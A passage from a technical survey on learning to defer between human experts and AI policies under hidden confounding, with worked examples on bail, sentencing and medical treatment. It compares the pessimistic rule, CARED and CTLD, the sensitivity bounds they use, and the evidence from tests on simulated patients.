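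Sentencing is harder, because the law allows a judge to pursue several goals at once. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that risk scores lead judges to give longer sentences to defendants with high scores and shorter ones to defendants with low scores. But a judge who gives a young offender a short sentence despite a high score may think that young people are less to blame, and reoffending rates cannot show that she is wrong. Angelova and colleagues make this point about their own method, which suits bail because bail judges have a single permitted goal. In medicine, a physician's unusual treatment choice could be called a mistake only if the loss included what patients care about.

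### Which people and which cases

A router that used one average human risk for the mid-Atlantic court would leave every case to the algorithm, since the average judge does worse. It would then lose whatever the best tenth of judges could add. A router that used each judge's own risk could send cases to those judges and no others.

Whether an algorithm improves on human decisions also depends on the kind of case. In Rambachan's simulations for New York, an algorithm made the decisions at the two ends of the risk range in place of judges who had made detectable mistakes there. The result was at least as good as the existing system whatever weight he gave to missed court dates relative to jailing, and up to 20 per cent better in the worst case that the data allowed. Replacing judges entirely, by contrast, could make the worst case up to 25 per cent worse than under the judges. This fits with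 judges knowing something useful about defendants of middling risk. It may also reflect the calculation, which assumes the worst about people whom the algorithm would release but judges had jailed.

Evidence from other fields is just as mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Abaluck and others of patients with atrial fibrillation, the irregular heartbeat in the blood-thinner example. Measurable differences between patients didn't justify most departures from the treatment guidelines, and many physicians' decisions were no better than random. But Assamidanov and Powell (2023), in *Striking a Balance*, found that parolees reoffended less when parole officers assigned them closer supervision than an algorithm recommended. Closer supervision might reduce reoffending for almost anyone, so this doesn't show that the officers picked the right people.

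A designer therefore needs to estimate the shortfall for each person on each kind of case, and even large datasets contain few cases for each combination. The average judge in the mid-Atlantic court handled about 610 cases in three and a half years and released about 500 defendants. At a misconduct rate of 16 per cent, the standard error of a judge's rate is about 1.6 points, before adding any uncertainty about the algorithm's rate. The high-skill judges were on average only 1.5 points better than the algorithm, so Angelova and colleagues report the share of judges who do better or worse than it and warn that their estimates are generally too imprecise to assess individual judges. Dividing the cases into five kinds would leave about a hundred released defendants per judge for each kind and raise the standard error to about 3.6 points.

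If the court chose the judges with the lowest misconduct rates, many of them would have been lucky rather than skilled. The usual correction moves each judge's estimate towards the average of their colleagues, and moves it further for judges who have decided fewer cases. A new judge's estimate would therefore start close to the average for each kind of case. In this court, the algorithm would then decide most of the new judge's cases, so the court would be slow to learn whether that judge is one of the exceptions.

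## Estimating both risks from past human decisions

The routing rule uses the human's risk h(x) and the AI policy's risk m(x) for each record *x*. Past decisions reveal h(x) much more directly than m(x). If the same people keep deciding in the same way, h(x) is the average loss that followed their past decisions on instances with record *x*. The hospital doesn't need to know what the physician saw or why she prescribed, because the outcomes already reflect how she used that information.

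The AI policy's risk is harder to estimate because it depends on actions the physician may not have taken. The only evidence about those actions comes from other patients for whom a physician chose them.

A similar problem can affect the estimate of human risk when several people share the work. To estimate each person's risk, Gao and Yin give more weight to the cases that person handled but was unlikely to receive. This works if past assignment depended only on the record. If a nurse sent the patients who looked most ill to the senior physician, in ways the record didn't capture, the estimate of the physician's risk would be too high.

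### How the records mislead

The *propensity* of an action is the probability that the human takes it. The *nominal propensity* is this probability given only the recorded features, and it can be estimated from past decisions. The *true propensity* is the probability given both the recorded features and the hidden information. *Hidden confounding* is the bias that arises when hidden information affects both the human's action and the outcome.

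The one-record example shows how large this bias can be. Suppose a human with q = 0.8 has decided 1,000 past instances, half of them with U = 1.

| | Human took action 1 | Human took action 0 |
|---|---|---|
| U = 1 | 400 instances, loss −2 | 100 instances, loss 0 |
| U = 0 | 100 instances, loss 0 | 400 instances, loss −1 |
| Average loss in the records | −1.6 | −0.8 |
| True average if everyone got this action | −1 | −0.5 |

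The records contain the actions and losses but not U. Both actions look better than they are, because the human mostly took each one when it was going to work. The human's average loss of −1.2 is correct.

A naive router takes the recorded averages at face value. It compares −1.6 for the AI with −1.2 for the human, so it keeps every instance with the AI. The AI then takes action 1 every time and gets −1. The router would make the same choice even with a million past instances.

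A naive router never gains by choosing the human over a fully flexible AI policy. For any record, the human's average is a mixture of the averages for the separate actions, here half −1.6 and half −0.8. The AI can choose the action with the lowest average, which can't be above the mixture. Even a human who was always right would appear to do worse than the AI.

Gao and Yin's paper has a sign error in this example. It gives the recorded average for action 0 as −0.5 + γ, or −0.2, where γ = q − 0.5. The correct formula is −0.5 − γ, which gives −0.8. The error doesn't affect the paper's conclusion, because action 1 looks better either way.

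Hidden confounding has misled medical researchers. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) describes an observational study which suggested that hormone replacement therapy reduced coronary heart disease by 40 to 50 per cent. In a parallel randomised trial, researchers had to stop the hormone group early because heart disease had risen dangerously. One explanation is that women who chose the therapy also tended to exercise and eat well. *Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap* (Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya, 2017) gives a similar example. A 1990 review concluded that the data strongly supported a protective effect of dietary carotenoids against lung cancer. Four years later, a large trial found 18 per cent more lung cancer among men who took beta carotene.

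The bias can also go the other way. If physicians give a drug mainly to the sickest patients, it will look less effective than it is.

### Limiting the effect of hidden information

If the hospital knew the true propensities, it could correct the averages by *inverse propensity weighting*, which weights each instance by 1/(propensity of the action taken). In the example, the human took action 1 in 400 instances where U was 1 and 100 where U was 0. The true propensity was 0.8 in the first group, so each instance counts 1.25 times. It was 0.2 in the second, so each instance counts 5 times. Each group then counts as 500 instances, as it would if everyone had received action 1, and the weighted average is −1, the true value.

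The hospital knows only the nominal propensity, which is 0.5 for every instance. One way forward is to assume a limit on how far the true propensity can be from the nominal one. Zhao and colleagues trace the *marginal sensitivity model*, which sets such a limit, to a 2006 paper by Tan. Let *e* be the true propensity of the action taken and *ẽ* the nominal one. The model assumes that

1/Γ ≤ [e / (1 − e)] / [ẽ / (1 − ẽ)] ≤ Γ

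The fraction e / (1 − e) is the odds of the action. The *confounding bound*, Γ, is the largest factor by which hidden information may raise or lower those odds. If Γ is 1, hidden information doesn't change the odds, and the recorded averages are correct apart from random error. In the example, the nominal odds are 1 and the true odds are either 4 or 1/4, so the true Γ is 4.

The limit on the odds implies a limit on the weights. Write W = 1/e for the true weight and W̃ = 1/ẽ for the nominal one. The true odds are then 1/(W − 1) and the nominal odds are 1/(W̃ − 1), so the ratio in the middle of the model is (W̃ − 1)/(W − 1). Solving both inequalities for W gives

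1 + (W̃ − 1)/Γ ≤ W ≤ 1 + Γ(W̃ − 1)

With a nominal propensity of 0.5 and Γ = 4, each weight must lie between 1.25 and 5. The true weights in the example are exactly at these limits.

Gao and Yin define the true propensity using the potential outcome Y(*a*) instead of U. This is enough because hidden information causes bias only to the extent that the human's choices vary with the potential outcome. Using Y(*a*) instead of U makes no difference in the example, because Y(1) determines U.

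Values of Γ from different papers are not always comparable. Rosenbaum's older model limits the odds ratio between two instances with the same record, while the marginal model limits the odds ratio between each instance and the average for its record. The human with q = 0.8 has odds of 4 in one state and 1/4 in the other, so the same behaviour has a Γ of 4 in the marginal model and 16 in Rosenbaum's.

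### The pessimistic rule

The *pessimistic rule* uses the highest AI risk compatible with the data and the confounding bound. It sends an instance to the human if the human's risk plus the handling cost is lower than this value. The human's risk needs no such adjustment because the hospital observes it directly.

The worst case for an action is the highest average loss that the allowed weights can produce. This average is the weighted sum of losses divided by the sum of the weights, known as a self-normalised estimate. Giving an instance more weight raises the average if the instance's loss is above the average and lowers it if the loss is below. The worst case therefore gives bad outcomes their highest allowed weights and good outcomes their lowest.

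This makes the search fast. The algorithm sorts the instances by loss and gives them all their lowest weight. It then raises the weights to their upper limit one at a time, starting with the highest loss, and stops when the weighted average begins to fall. For example, suppose action 1 has five instances, four with a loss of −2 and one with a loss of 0, and each weight can range from 1.25 to 5. With every weight at 1.25, the average is −1.6. Raising the weight of the instance with a loss of 0 to 5 moves the average to −1. Raising the weight of one of the other instances to 5 as well would lower it to −1.27, so the worst case is −1.

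For any Γ, the worst-case risk of action 1 in this example is

−1.6 / (0.8 + 0.2Γ)

| Assumed Γ | Worst-case risk of action 1 | Human's risk | Pessimistic rule chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.6 | −1.2 | AI |
| 2 | −1.33 | −1.2 | AI |
| 8/3 | −1.2 | −1.2 | either |
| 4 | −1 | −1.2 | human |
| 10 | −0.57 | −1.2 | human |

At the true Γ of 4, the worst case equals the true risk, and the rule routes the instances to the human. The decision switches to the AI below Γ = 8/3, a value at which hidden information can move a 50 per cent chance of action 1 to about 73 per cent. A hospital that thinks its physicians respond less strongly to hidden information will therefore keep the instances with the AI.

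Gao and Yin don't divide by the sum of the weights in this example, and they get a range of −4 to −1 for action 1. The average loss can't be −4, because no loss is below −2. Their method itself divides by the sum, which rules out such values.

The pessimistic rule can send an instance to the human even when it is clear which action is better. Gutman, Sheiba and colleagues (2025), in *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations*, suggest a different rule, which withholds a recommendation when the range of possible treatment effects includes both benefit and harm. In the example at Γ = 4, the risk of action 1 is between −1.88 and −1, and that of action 0 is between −0.94 and −0.5. Action 1 is better in every case, so a system using their rule would recommend it, whereas the pessimistic rule sends the instance to the human.

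#### Training with many records

With many different records, Gao and Yin train the AI policy π and the router φ together. To compare the system with the human working alone, they minimise

max over W of Σₐ avg_W[(1 − φ(X)) · π(a | X) · Y, action a] − avg[(1 − φ(X)) · (Y + C(X))]

Here avg_W is the weighted average over past instances in which the human took action *a*, and avg is the ordinary average over all past instances. As before, φ(X) is the probability of routing an instance to the human. The part with the weights is the worst-case risk of the AI on the instances it would keep. The part after the minus sign is the human's risk on those same instances, including the handling cost. Instances routed to the human don't appear because the human decides them either way.

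Training repeats two steps many times. The algorithm first finds the worst weights for the current policy and router by sorting and searching, then adjusts the policy and router slightly to lower the resulting risk.

Gao and Yin also give a version that compares the system with a fixed baseline policy. The baseline dropped out of the proof of the routing theorem, where every risk was known, but it matters under the pessimistic rule because its risk is also uncertain and the worst weights depend on which policies are being compared.

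Suppose the baseline in the example always takes action 1, and Γ is 4. Routing to the human gives −1.2, but the baseline could be as good as −1.88, so routing might be 0.68 worse. The version that compares the system with the baseline therefore keeps every instance with the AI. The version that compares the system with the human sends every instance to the human, because the AI might be 0.2 worse than she is.

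*Interval Estimation of Individual-Level Causal Effects Under Unobserved Confounding* (2018) derives the same pattern for an AI that works without a human. The best pessimistic policy keeps the baseline's action wherever the treatment effect could be zero, so the cautious choice depends on what the hospital does now.

### What the guarantee covers

Gao and Yin prove that, with high probability, the system's true risk relative to the baseline is at most the worst-case value calculated from the data plus an error that shrinks as data accumulate. They prove a matching result for the comparison with the human. If the calculated value is below zero by more than this error, the system is very likely an improvement. The lowest possible value is never above zero if the system can copy whatever it is compared with, for instance by sending every instance to the human.

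The guarantee has several conditions:

- The true weights must lie within the limits, so the assumed Γ must be at least as large as the true one.
- Every action must have some minimum probability for every instance, even given the hidden information. Statisticians call this *overlap*.
- Losses and handling costs must be bounded.
- The policy and the router must come from classes that are not too flexible, such as logistic models, so that they can't simply fit noise.

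The comparison with the human also assumes that she goes on deciding as she did before.

Overlap often fails in medicine. If physicians never give a blood thinner to patients with a certain combination of diagnoses, the data contain no evidence of how such patients respond to it. Gutman and colleagues recommend deferring to clinicians on patients who almost always got the same treatment. They add that clinicians seldom need a model's advice about those patients.

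The proven error term is very large in finite samples. In the example, losses lie between −2 and 2, and there are two actions, no handling cost and a minimum propensity of 0.2. With these values, the main part of the error falls below 0.1 at 95 per cent confidence only with about 90 million past instances. Actual random errors are much smaller. With 1,000 instances, the standard error of the recorded −1.6 is about 0.04. The theorem shows that the method becomes safe as data accumulate, but a hospital with a few thousand patients can't use it to establish that its system is safe.

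Training is also not guaranteed to find the lowest possible value. In their simulations, Kallus and Zhou therefore start training from 15 random points and keep the best result. If its value is above zero, they use the baseline policy.

### What pessimism costs

The guarantee protects against doing worse than the human but does not make the routing optimal. The table applies the pessimistic rule with an assumed Γ of 4 to four humans in the one-record example. There is no handling cost, and the AI's true risk is −1 throughout.

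| Human's q | Human's risk | Recorded average for action 1 | Worst case at Γ = 4 | Rule chooses | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | −1.43 | −1.9 | −1.65 | AI | human |
| 0.8 | −1.2 | −1.6 | −1 | human | human |
| 0.6 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −0.55 | human | AI |
| 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −0.12 | human | AI |

The human with q = 0.6 responds only weakly to the hidden information, and her true Γ is 1.5. At that value, the AI's worst case would be −1, and the rule would correctly leave the instances with the AI. An assumed Γ of 4 allows for much more bias than there is, so the rule routes every instance to her, which raises the risk by 0.1 per instance.

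The human with q = 0.2 usually picks the wrong action and does worse than guessing. Her true Γ is 4, so the assumed value is correct, but the rule still sends her every instance, at a loss of 0.7 each. This happens because the confounding bound limits how strongly hidden information affects her choices but not in which direction. The records overstate the AI's risk because she tended to take action 1 when it was going to fail. The rule also allows for the opposite bias, which raises its estimate of the AI's risk even further. The naive router would make the right decision here, because −0.4 is below −0.3.

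Neither error breaks the guarantee, since the system does exactly as well as the human. But "safe" here means only that the system should be no worse than current practice, so a hospital that adopts the rule for its safety could keep using a poor decision-maker indefinitely.

Γ = 4 is too small for the human with q = 0.95, whose true Γ is 19, so the conditions of the guarantee don't hold. Her choices are so good that the records contain few bad outcomes of action 1, and the rule can't give them enough weight at Γ = 4 to correct the bias. If she were always right, she would never take the wrong action, so overlap would fail and the records would contain no bad outcomes of action 1. The worst case would then stay at −2 for every finite Γ, and the rule would never choose her. With Γ fixed at 4, the rule sends instances to everyone with q below 8/9, including people who should not have them,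 and to no one above it.

Kallus and Zhou trained hormone therapy policies on the records of 48,458 women in an observational study and tested them on 13,594 women in a randomised trial. The outcome combined blood pressure with an artificial treatment benefit, which they varied. With a moderate benefit, the pessimistic policy did better than treating nobody at moderate values of Γ, while methods that ignored hidden confounding did worse. With a large benefit, the pessimistic policy did worse than a method that ignored confounding, because it treated too few women.

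Some of the pessimism is avoidable. In the one-record example, the 500 instances of action 1 represent all 1,000 instances, so their true weights must average exactly 2. The worst-case weights at Γ = 8/3 average only 1.83, so no real situation could produce them. Requiring an average of 2 raises the Γ at which the decision changes from 8/3 to 3. Gao and Yin acknowledge that their bounds could be sharper and cite work by Dorn and Guo. Kallus and Zhou propose another refinement, which also limits the average distance between the true and nominal weights. It suits settings where hidden information matters only for a few exceptional patients.

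### Choosing the confounding bound

Designers usually choose Γ by measuring how much the recorded features influence the human's choices. Following a method by Hsu and Small, Gao and Yin suggest re-estimating the propensities without one recorded feature and calculating how far the odds move. The designers then ask people who know the work whether the hidden information could matter as much as that feature.

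For example, suppose physicians give the blood thinner to half of all patients with otherwise identical records, but to 60 per cent of those with good kidney tests and 40 per cent of those with bad ones. Leaving out the kidney tests changes the odds of treatment by a factor of 1.5. If the physicians say the bedside findings influence them about as much as the kidney tests do, 1.5 is a reasonable value for Γ. Gao and Yin add that a group of related features may be a better stand-in for hidden information than a single feature.

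In the hormone therapy data, Kallus and Zhou found that leaving out a single feature usually changed the odds by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2, though age had a larger effect. They then checked how policies trained with one value of Γ would do if the true value were different. A policy trained at 1.05 could do considerably worse than the baseline if the true value was 1.1 or 1.2, while one trained at 1.14 was safe up to 1.2. A hospital can plot the same comparison to see how much protection it gains from a larger Γ and how much performance it loses.

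This comparison may underestimate Γ in the settings where routing to a human is most useful. Hidden features can influence a decision more than recorded ones do. For example, a physician may react more strongly to bruises than to anything on the record. In the one-record example, there are no useful recorded features, so the method would suggest a Γ near 1 when the true value is 4.

The data also cannot show whether the chosen value is right. Suppose that in another clinic, the human picks actions by tossing a coin. Action 1 has a loss of −2 for 80 per cent of instances and 0 for the rest, while action 0 has a loss of −1 for 80 per cent and 0 for the rest. The records from this clinic would look exactly like those of the human with q = 0.8. Half the instances would get each action, with average losses of −1.6 for action 1 and −0.8 for action 0. But there is no confounding in this clinic,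 so the AI really would achieve −1.6 and should get every instance. The correct decisions for the two clinics are therefore opposite, and no statistical test on the records can show which clinic they came from.

A hospital can report the value at which the decision changes instead of committing to one value. In the example, the designers could ask physicians whether something they see at the bedside might raise the probability of a choice from 50 per cent to 73 per cent or more. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues used this kind of argument in 1959, when sceptics suggested that a genetic predisposition might explain the link between smoking and lung cancer. Zhao and colleagues recount that, to explain the whole link, the predisposition would have had to be nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, which few people found plausible.

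The answer is often less clear when a patient needs several decisions in a row, because hidden information can influence each of them. Starting a blood thinner is a single decision, for example, but reviewing the dose every few months is a series of decisions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports this pattern for sepsis treatment and for a trial with autistic children, using a bound like Rosenbaum's. Comparisons between policies held up at a Γ above 5 when only one decision was confounded, but the bounds stopped being informative at around 1.5 when every decision could be confounded.

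### What a randomised trial would add

When the range of possible risks is too wide to settle the decision, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends collecting data that resolve the confounding. In a randomised trial, the true propensity is the same for every instance with a given record, so Γ is 1 by design. In the one-record example, taking action 1 on 400 randomly chosen instances would give an average near −1 with a standard error of 0.05. That is enough to show that the AI does worse than the human's −1.2, which a million ordinary records can't show.

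A trial can also test an assumed Γ. If the trial gives −1 for action 1 and past records give −1.6, Γ must be at least 4 to explain the difference. The hospital could use that result when choosing a bound for similar decisions it can't randomise.

However, a trial that randomises treatments provides no new information about the human's risk, because nobody in it chooses the treatments. Estimates of that risk still have to come from ordinary practice. The participants may also differ from the patients the system will be used for. The hormone therapy trial, for example, included few of the younger women for whom the treatment might have been worthwhile.

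A hospital could answer the routing question more directly by randomly assigning patients to the physician or the AI policy and comparing the average observed losses for each kind of record. These averages would estimate both risks without a confounding bound. The physician would be working alongside the AI during the trial, so her results would also reflect any change in how she decides. Because the AI would make real treatment decisions for some patients, the hospital would need good reason beforehand to think the policy was safe. The pessimistic rule could help by identifying records for which even the worst case for the AI is acceptable.

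## Routers trained under hidden confounding and how they performed

Researchers have proposed at least three other ways to train a router on past decisions that hidden information may have biased. Like the pessimistic rule, all three assume a confounding bound Γ, called Λ in two of the papers. Only one of the three methods uses the human's risk, although that risk is one side of the comparison in the routing theorem.

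Each design first computes the lowest and highest average loss that the records and Γ allow for each action. The tightest such range is the *sharp interval*. In the one-record example with q = 0.8 and Γ = 4, the earlier range for action 1 was −1.88 to −1. Requiring the weights to average 2 narrows it to −1.75 to −1. The losses from action 0 are half as large, so its sharp interval runs from −0.875 to −0.5.

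### Deferring when either action could be better

*Quantifying Ignorance in Individual-Level Causal-Effect Estimates under Hidden Confounding* (Jesson, Mindermann and colleagues, 2021) calculates an interval for the treatment effect, E[Y(1) − Y(0) | x]. Its lower end is the lowest possible loss of action 1 minus the highest possible loss of action 0, and its upper end is the highest possible loss of action 1 minus the lowest possible loss of action 0. The system recommends an action only if the whole interval lies on one side of zero and otherwise defers, as in the rule that Gutman and colleagues later suggested. The B-Learner (Oprescu and colleagues, 2023) estimates the intervals differently but leads to the same deferral rule.

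Jesson and colleagues' interval also widens when a patient is unlike those in the data, or when patients with similar records nearly always received the same treatment. They train several neural networks, which tend to disagree where data are scarce, and extend the interval by two standard deviations of that disagreement. The router may therefore defer a patient from a group that the hospital has never treated, even if Γ is 1.

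Deferring here can mean consulting an expert, using a safe default treatment, or collecting more data. The rule therefore withholds unreliable recommendations without estimating how well an expert would do.

In the one-record example with q = 0.8, the effect interval runs from −1.25 to −0.125, so the system always takes action 1. Its risk is −1, although the human's would be lower, at −1.2. With q = 0.2, the sharp intervals are −1 to −0.25 for action 1 and −0.5 to −0.125 for action 0. The effect interval, −0.875 to 0.25, now contains zero, so the system defers to the human, whose risk is −0.3.

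Both decisions are wrong for the same reason. The recorded averages are −2q for action 1 and −q for action 0, so the gap between them grows with the human's skill. When the human is skilled, action 1 looks clearly better, so the rule does not defer to her. At Γ = 4, it defers to every human with q up to 0.6 and to none above that, although by the routing theorem it should defer only when q is above 2/3. Other examples would give different results, but this one shows that uncertainty about the treatment effect can be a poor guide to whether the human will do better.

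### A deferral cost that uses the observed outcome

*When to Act and When to Ask* describes CARED, short for Causal Action Recommendation with Expert Deferral. CARED treats routing as a classification problem with three possible answers, which are action 1, action 0 and deferral. It gives each past instance a cost for each answer, then trains a model to choose low-cost answers from the recorded features. In terms of losses, the costs are

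cost of action *a* = highest possible average loss of *a* − lowest possible average loss of the other action

cost of deferring = loss observed after the human's decision − highest possible average loss of the action she did not take

The penalty for an action is the most that the AI could regret choosing it. The penalty for deferring reflects the human's risk, because the observed losses on instances with the same record average out to h(x). CARED can therefore learn that an expert is good with some kinds of patient and bad with others. It needs past decisions by the same experts who will receive the deferred cases, so it cannot be applied directly to a new expert.

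This is the conservative version of the deferral cost. The paper also offers an optimistic version, which subtracts the *lowest* possible loss of the action not taken. This raises the deferral cost, so the system defers less often.

With q = 0.8, action 1 has a cost of −0.125. The conservative cost of deferring averages −1.2 + 0.75 = −0.45, which is lower, so CARED correctly chooses the human. The optimistic cost of deferring is about 0.11, so the optimistic version wrongly keeps the instances with the AI. With q = 0.2, action 1 has a cost of 0.25. The conservative cost of deferring is about −0.11, so CARED wrongly sends the instances to the human. The optimistic cost is 0.45, so the optimistic version correctly keeps them with the AI.

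The outcome in both cases depends on which version is used, and neither version gets both right. CARED measures the human's risk but doesn't compare it directly with the AI's. It compares the AI's worst case with the other action's best case, while the conservative version compares the human's results with the other action's worst case, which is an easier standard for the human to meet.

The paper proves that CARED's choice is at least as good as the human's and the effect-interval rule's if the intervals contain the patient's own potential outcomes. But the intervals describe averages over patients with the same record. In the one-record example, action 1 has a loss of either −2 or 0, and the interval from −1.75 to −1 contains neither. The condition therefore fails for every patient in the example, even though the intervals are correct.

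The theorem's conclusion can fail too. With q = 0.65 and Γ = 4, the effect-interval rule keeps the instances and gets −1, while conservative CARED defers them and gets −0.975. Lower is better, so CARED does slightly worse, contrary to the theorem.

The paper also suggests that a hospital may not need to know the true Γ. It could instead adjust the assumed value until the system defers as many cases as the staff can handle. This is practical, but Γ would then reflect the staff's workload rather than a belief about hidden information, and the intervals might no longer contain the true risks.

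### A target built from overlapping intervals

Li and colleagues object that CARED's deferral cost depends on single outcomes, which are noisy. In their example, where higher outcomes are better, a patient's average outcome could be from 5 to 15 under action 0 and from 8 to 18 under action 1. An expert chose action 1. CARED's conservative cost of deferring is 5 − 17 = −12 if the outcome was 17, but 5 − 9 = −4 if it was 9.

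The noise doesn't change the decision in this example. Action 1 has a loss of 7 and action 0 has a loss of 13, so deferring has the lowest loss with or without the noise. But the noise could matter in small datasets. In the one-record example with q = 0.8, the average of 25 of the human's losses has a standard error of 0.15, almost as large as her advantage of 0.2 over the AI. With 1,000 instances, the standard error is about 0.02.

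Their own method, causal-target-based learning to defer (CTLD), uses only the intervals to calculate a target for each past instance. The probability of deferring is the length of the overlap between the two intervals divided by the total length they cover. In the example, the overlap runs from 8 to 15 and the total from 5 to 18, which gives 7/13, or about 0.54.

The action probabilities depend on the midpoints, here 10 and 13. Dividing their difference by the total length gives 3/13, and the probability of action 1 is then

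1 / (1 + exp(−2 × 3/13)) ≈ 0.61

Action 0 gets the remaining 0.39. CTLD trains a model to reproduce these three numbers from the recorded features, then chooses the answer with the highest number.

The two action probabilities add up to 1, and the deferral probability is separate, so one action always has a probability of at least 0.5. The system defers only if the overlap exceeds that probability. In the example, action 1's probability of 0.61 is higher than the overlap of 0.54, so a model that matched the target exactly would choose action 1 without asking the expert. For two intervals of equal length, the overlap has to exceed about 60 per cent for the system to defer.

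Single outcomes are noisy estimates of the human's average loss, and CTLD avoids that noise by leaving the average loss out. In the one-record example at Γ = 4, the overlap is never more than 2/7, so CTLD keeps the instances with the AI whatever the human's q, which is right when q = 0.2 but wrong when q = 0.8.

| Design | Uses the human's risk? | Choice for q = 0.8 (human is better) | Choice for q = 0.2 (AI is better) |
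|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic rule | yes | human | human |
| Effect interval | no | AI | human |
| CARED, conservative | yes | human | human |
| CARED, optimistic | yes | AI | AI |
| CTLD | no | AI | AI |

Li and colleagues prove that a model with low training error has regret close to that of the best policy *according to the target*. The proof justifies the training method but not the target, which selects the worse choice when q = 0.8.

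### Tests on simulated patients

Both later papers reuse a simulation by Gao and Yin. Each simulated patient has five recorded features, and the hidden information is whether treating or not treating is better for that patient. A formula based on the recorded features sets how often the human treats patients with a given record. The hidden information then multiplies the odds of treatment by about 12 if treatment is better, and divides them by about 12 if it is worse. If the record alone gives even odds, the human picks the better action about 92 per cent of the time.

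*When to Act and When to Ask* reports ten trials, each with 2,000 patients for training and 10,000 for testing. The assumed Γ ranged from about 1 to about 55. CARED did better than the human at every value and better than all the other trained routers. The effect-interval rule used the same intervals as CARED, so the difference in their performance came from how they used them. This supports including the human's outcomes, at least when the human is as good as this one.

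Gao and Yin's method improved on the human only when the assumed Γ was fairly close to the true value, and it did noticeably worse at many other values. Their guarantee doesn't rule this out, because it requires a large enough Γ and applies only to comparisons with the baseline policy used in training, such as never treating anyone.

Li and colleagues ran the same simulation, also ten times. Their own router, CTLD, had the lowest regret of the trained routers at nearly every assumed Γ and came close to an oracle that always picks the better action. They report that CTLD remained stable when the assumed Γ was far from the true one but that CARED deteriorated significantly, whereas CARED's own paper calls it robust to such errors. Differences in how the two teams estimated the intervals may partly explain the disagreement, and a comparison by a third group would help to settle it.

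The simulation may also favour routers that rarely defer. A hidden factor changes the effect of treatment, but it also shifts the recorded features. Under the published formula, someone could guess this factor correctly from those features about 96 per cent of the time. The recorded features may therefore already contain much of the human's useful knowledge, so a good AI policy would gain little from deferring.

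Jesson and colleagues used a simpler simulation to measure the effect of assuming the wrong Γ. When their system was unsure, it defaulted to not treating, so no human took part. They measured the squared error in the policy's risk, multiplied by 100, over 50 random datasets. When the true Γ was about 4.5 and they assumed about 1.6, the error was 3.99. When they made the opposite mistake, it was 0.38. Assuming too little confounding therefore produced a much larger error than assuming too much, although this depends on how good the fallback is.

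### Tests on a child-development trial

The other shared dataset comes from the Infant Health and Development Program, a randomised trial that offered intensive child care and home visits to premature babies with low birth weight. The children's recorded features are real, but the outcomes are simulated, so researchers know what would have happened under either action. Jesson and colleagues created hidden confounding by removing one feature from the models' data.

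For the CARED tests, the researchers also changed the expert. The expert always chose the better action if the mother had worked during pregnancy (59 per cent of cases), and otherwise made the choices in the original data. Over 1,000 versions of the dataset, CARED did better on average than the expert at every assumed Γ. It also did better than the other routers when they deferred equally often. It did best when it deferred about 60 per cent of cases, close to the share in which the expert was perfect.

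This is the clearest evidence that a router can learn where an expert is strong. The test made this fairly easy, because the expert's strength depended on a recorded feature. Each version of the dataset had only 470 children for training, and a real physician's accuracy may depend on a combination of features that is harder to learn from so few cases.

Li and colleagues used 200 versions of the data. At each assumed Γ, CTLD achieved a higher average outcome than nearly all the other trained routers, while deferring less than a third as often as CARED. If this result holds up, CTLD would save considerable human time. The outcome measures don't account for that time, so adding a positive handling cost would increase CTLD's advantage.

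However, if the AI policy is usually better than the expert, a router can do well by deferring rarely, even if it is not especially good at choosing which cases to defer. Separating the two explanations would require comparing the routers at equal deferral rates, as the CARED paper did. Li and colleagues report outcomes and deferral rates separately for each assumed Γ. In another test, they gave deferral more weight in training, which raised the deferral rate but hardly changed the average outcome.

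### Where the hidden information came from

Gao and Yin also tested their method on 10,459 credit files, the International Stroke Trial and labels from five annotators. Treatment in the stroke trial was randomized, which is an advantage, but it also means the data contain no treatment choices by physicians who had seen something outside the record. Such choices have to be simulated.

In nearly all of these tests, the researchers simulated the human's hidden information or created it by removing a feature. The results show that the methods can work when their assumptions hold, but are weak evidence of how the methods would perform with real experts. In Gao and Yin's simulation, the hidden information always pushes the human towards the better action, by exactly the amount that the true Γ allows. Real experts can be pushed towards a worse action, like the bail judges who released fewer defendants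 after an unrelated violent crime.

The annotators are the closest thing to real experts in these tests. But each labelling task has a known correct answer, so it leaves out much of what makes treatment decisions difficult.

A more convincing test would need the real choices of physicians who have examined their patients, and the outcomes of treatments that those choices did not determine. A randomised trial could provide both if each physician recorded the treatment she would choose before one was assigned at random. Researchers could then estimate her risk from the patients who happened to receive her choice, and the risk of any AI policy from the two treatment groups. They could train each router on ordinary records from the same hospital and check its decisions against the trial.

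## Using the human's answer without handing over the decision

A physician's choice of treatment carries information about what she has seen, even if she doesn't make the final decision. If physicians usually withhold a blood thinner from bruised patients, her saying that she would withhold it is evidence that this patient has bruises. A system could ask what she would do and let a policy choose the treatment from her answer and the patient's record, instead of handing her the case.

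### The best use of the answer

Let A′ be the action the human would take if the decision were theirs, and let *a′* be one possible answer. For record *x*, the lowest risk a policy can reach with the answer is

s(x) = Σₐ′ P(a′ | x) · minₐ E[Y(a) | x, a′]

Here E[Y(a) | x, a′] is the average loss from action *a* among instances with record *x* for which the human would choose *a′*. For each human answer *a′*, the policy picks the action with the lowest average loss.

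A policy could simply copy the answer, in which case its risk would be h(x). It could also ignore the answer and give everyone the action that is best on average, in which case its risk would be r(x), the lowest possible for an AI policy. For each answer, the minimum in the formula is at least as low as the loss from copying or ignoring it. So for every record, before the cost of asking,

s(x) ≤ min(h(x), r(x))

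The risk can't fall below r⁺(x), because the answer reveals no more about the outcome than the record and the hidden information do.

In the one-record example, the human says "1" half the time, whatever the value of *q*. When the human says "1", U is 1 with probability *q*, so the average loss is −2*q* for action 1 and −(1 − *q*) for action 0. When the human says "0", the average loss is −2(1 − *q*) for action 1 and −*q* for action 0.

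| Human's q | Human decides | Best AI policy | Best policy with the answer | What that policy does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −1.2 | −1 | −1.2 | follows the human |
| 0.6 | −0.9 | −1 | −1 | always takes action 1 |
| 0.2 | −0.3 | −1 | −1.2 | does the opposite |

With q = 0.8, the policy follows the human's answer, so it gains nothing over routing. With q = 0.6, an answer of "0" makes action 0 more likely to be right, but action 1 still has the lower average loss (−0.8 against −0.6), so the policy takes action 1 whatever the human says.

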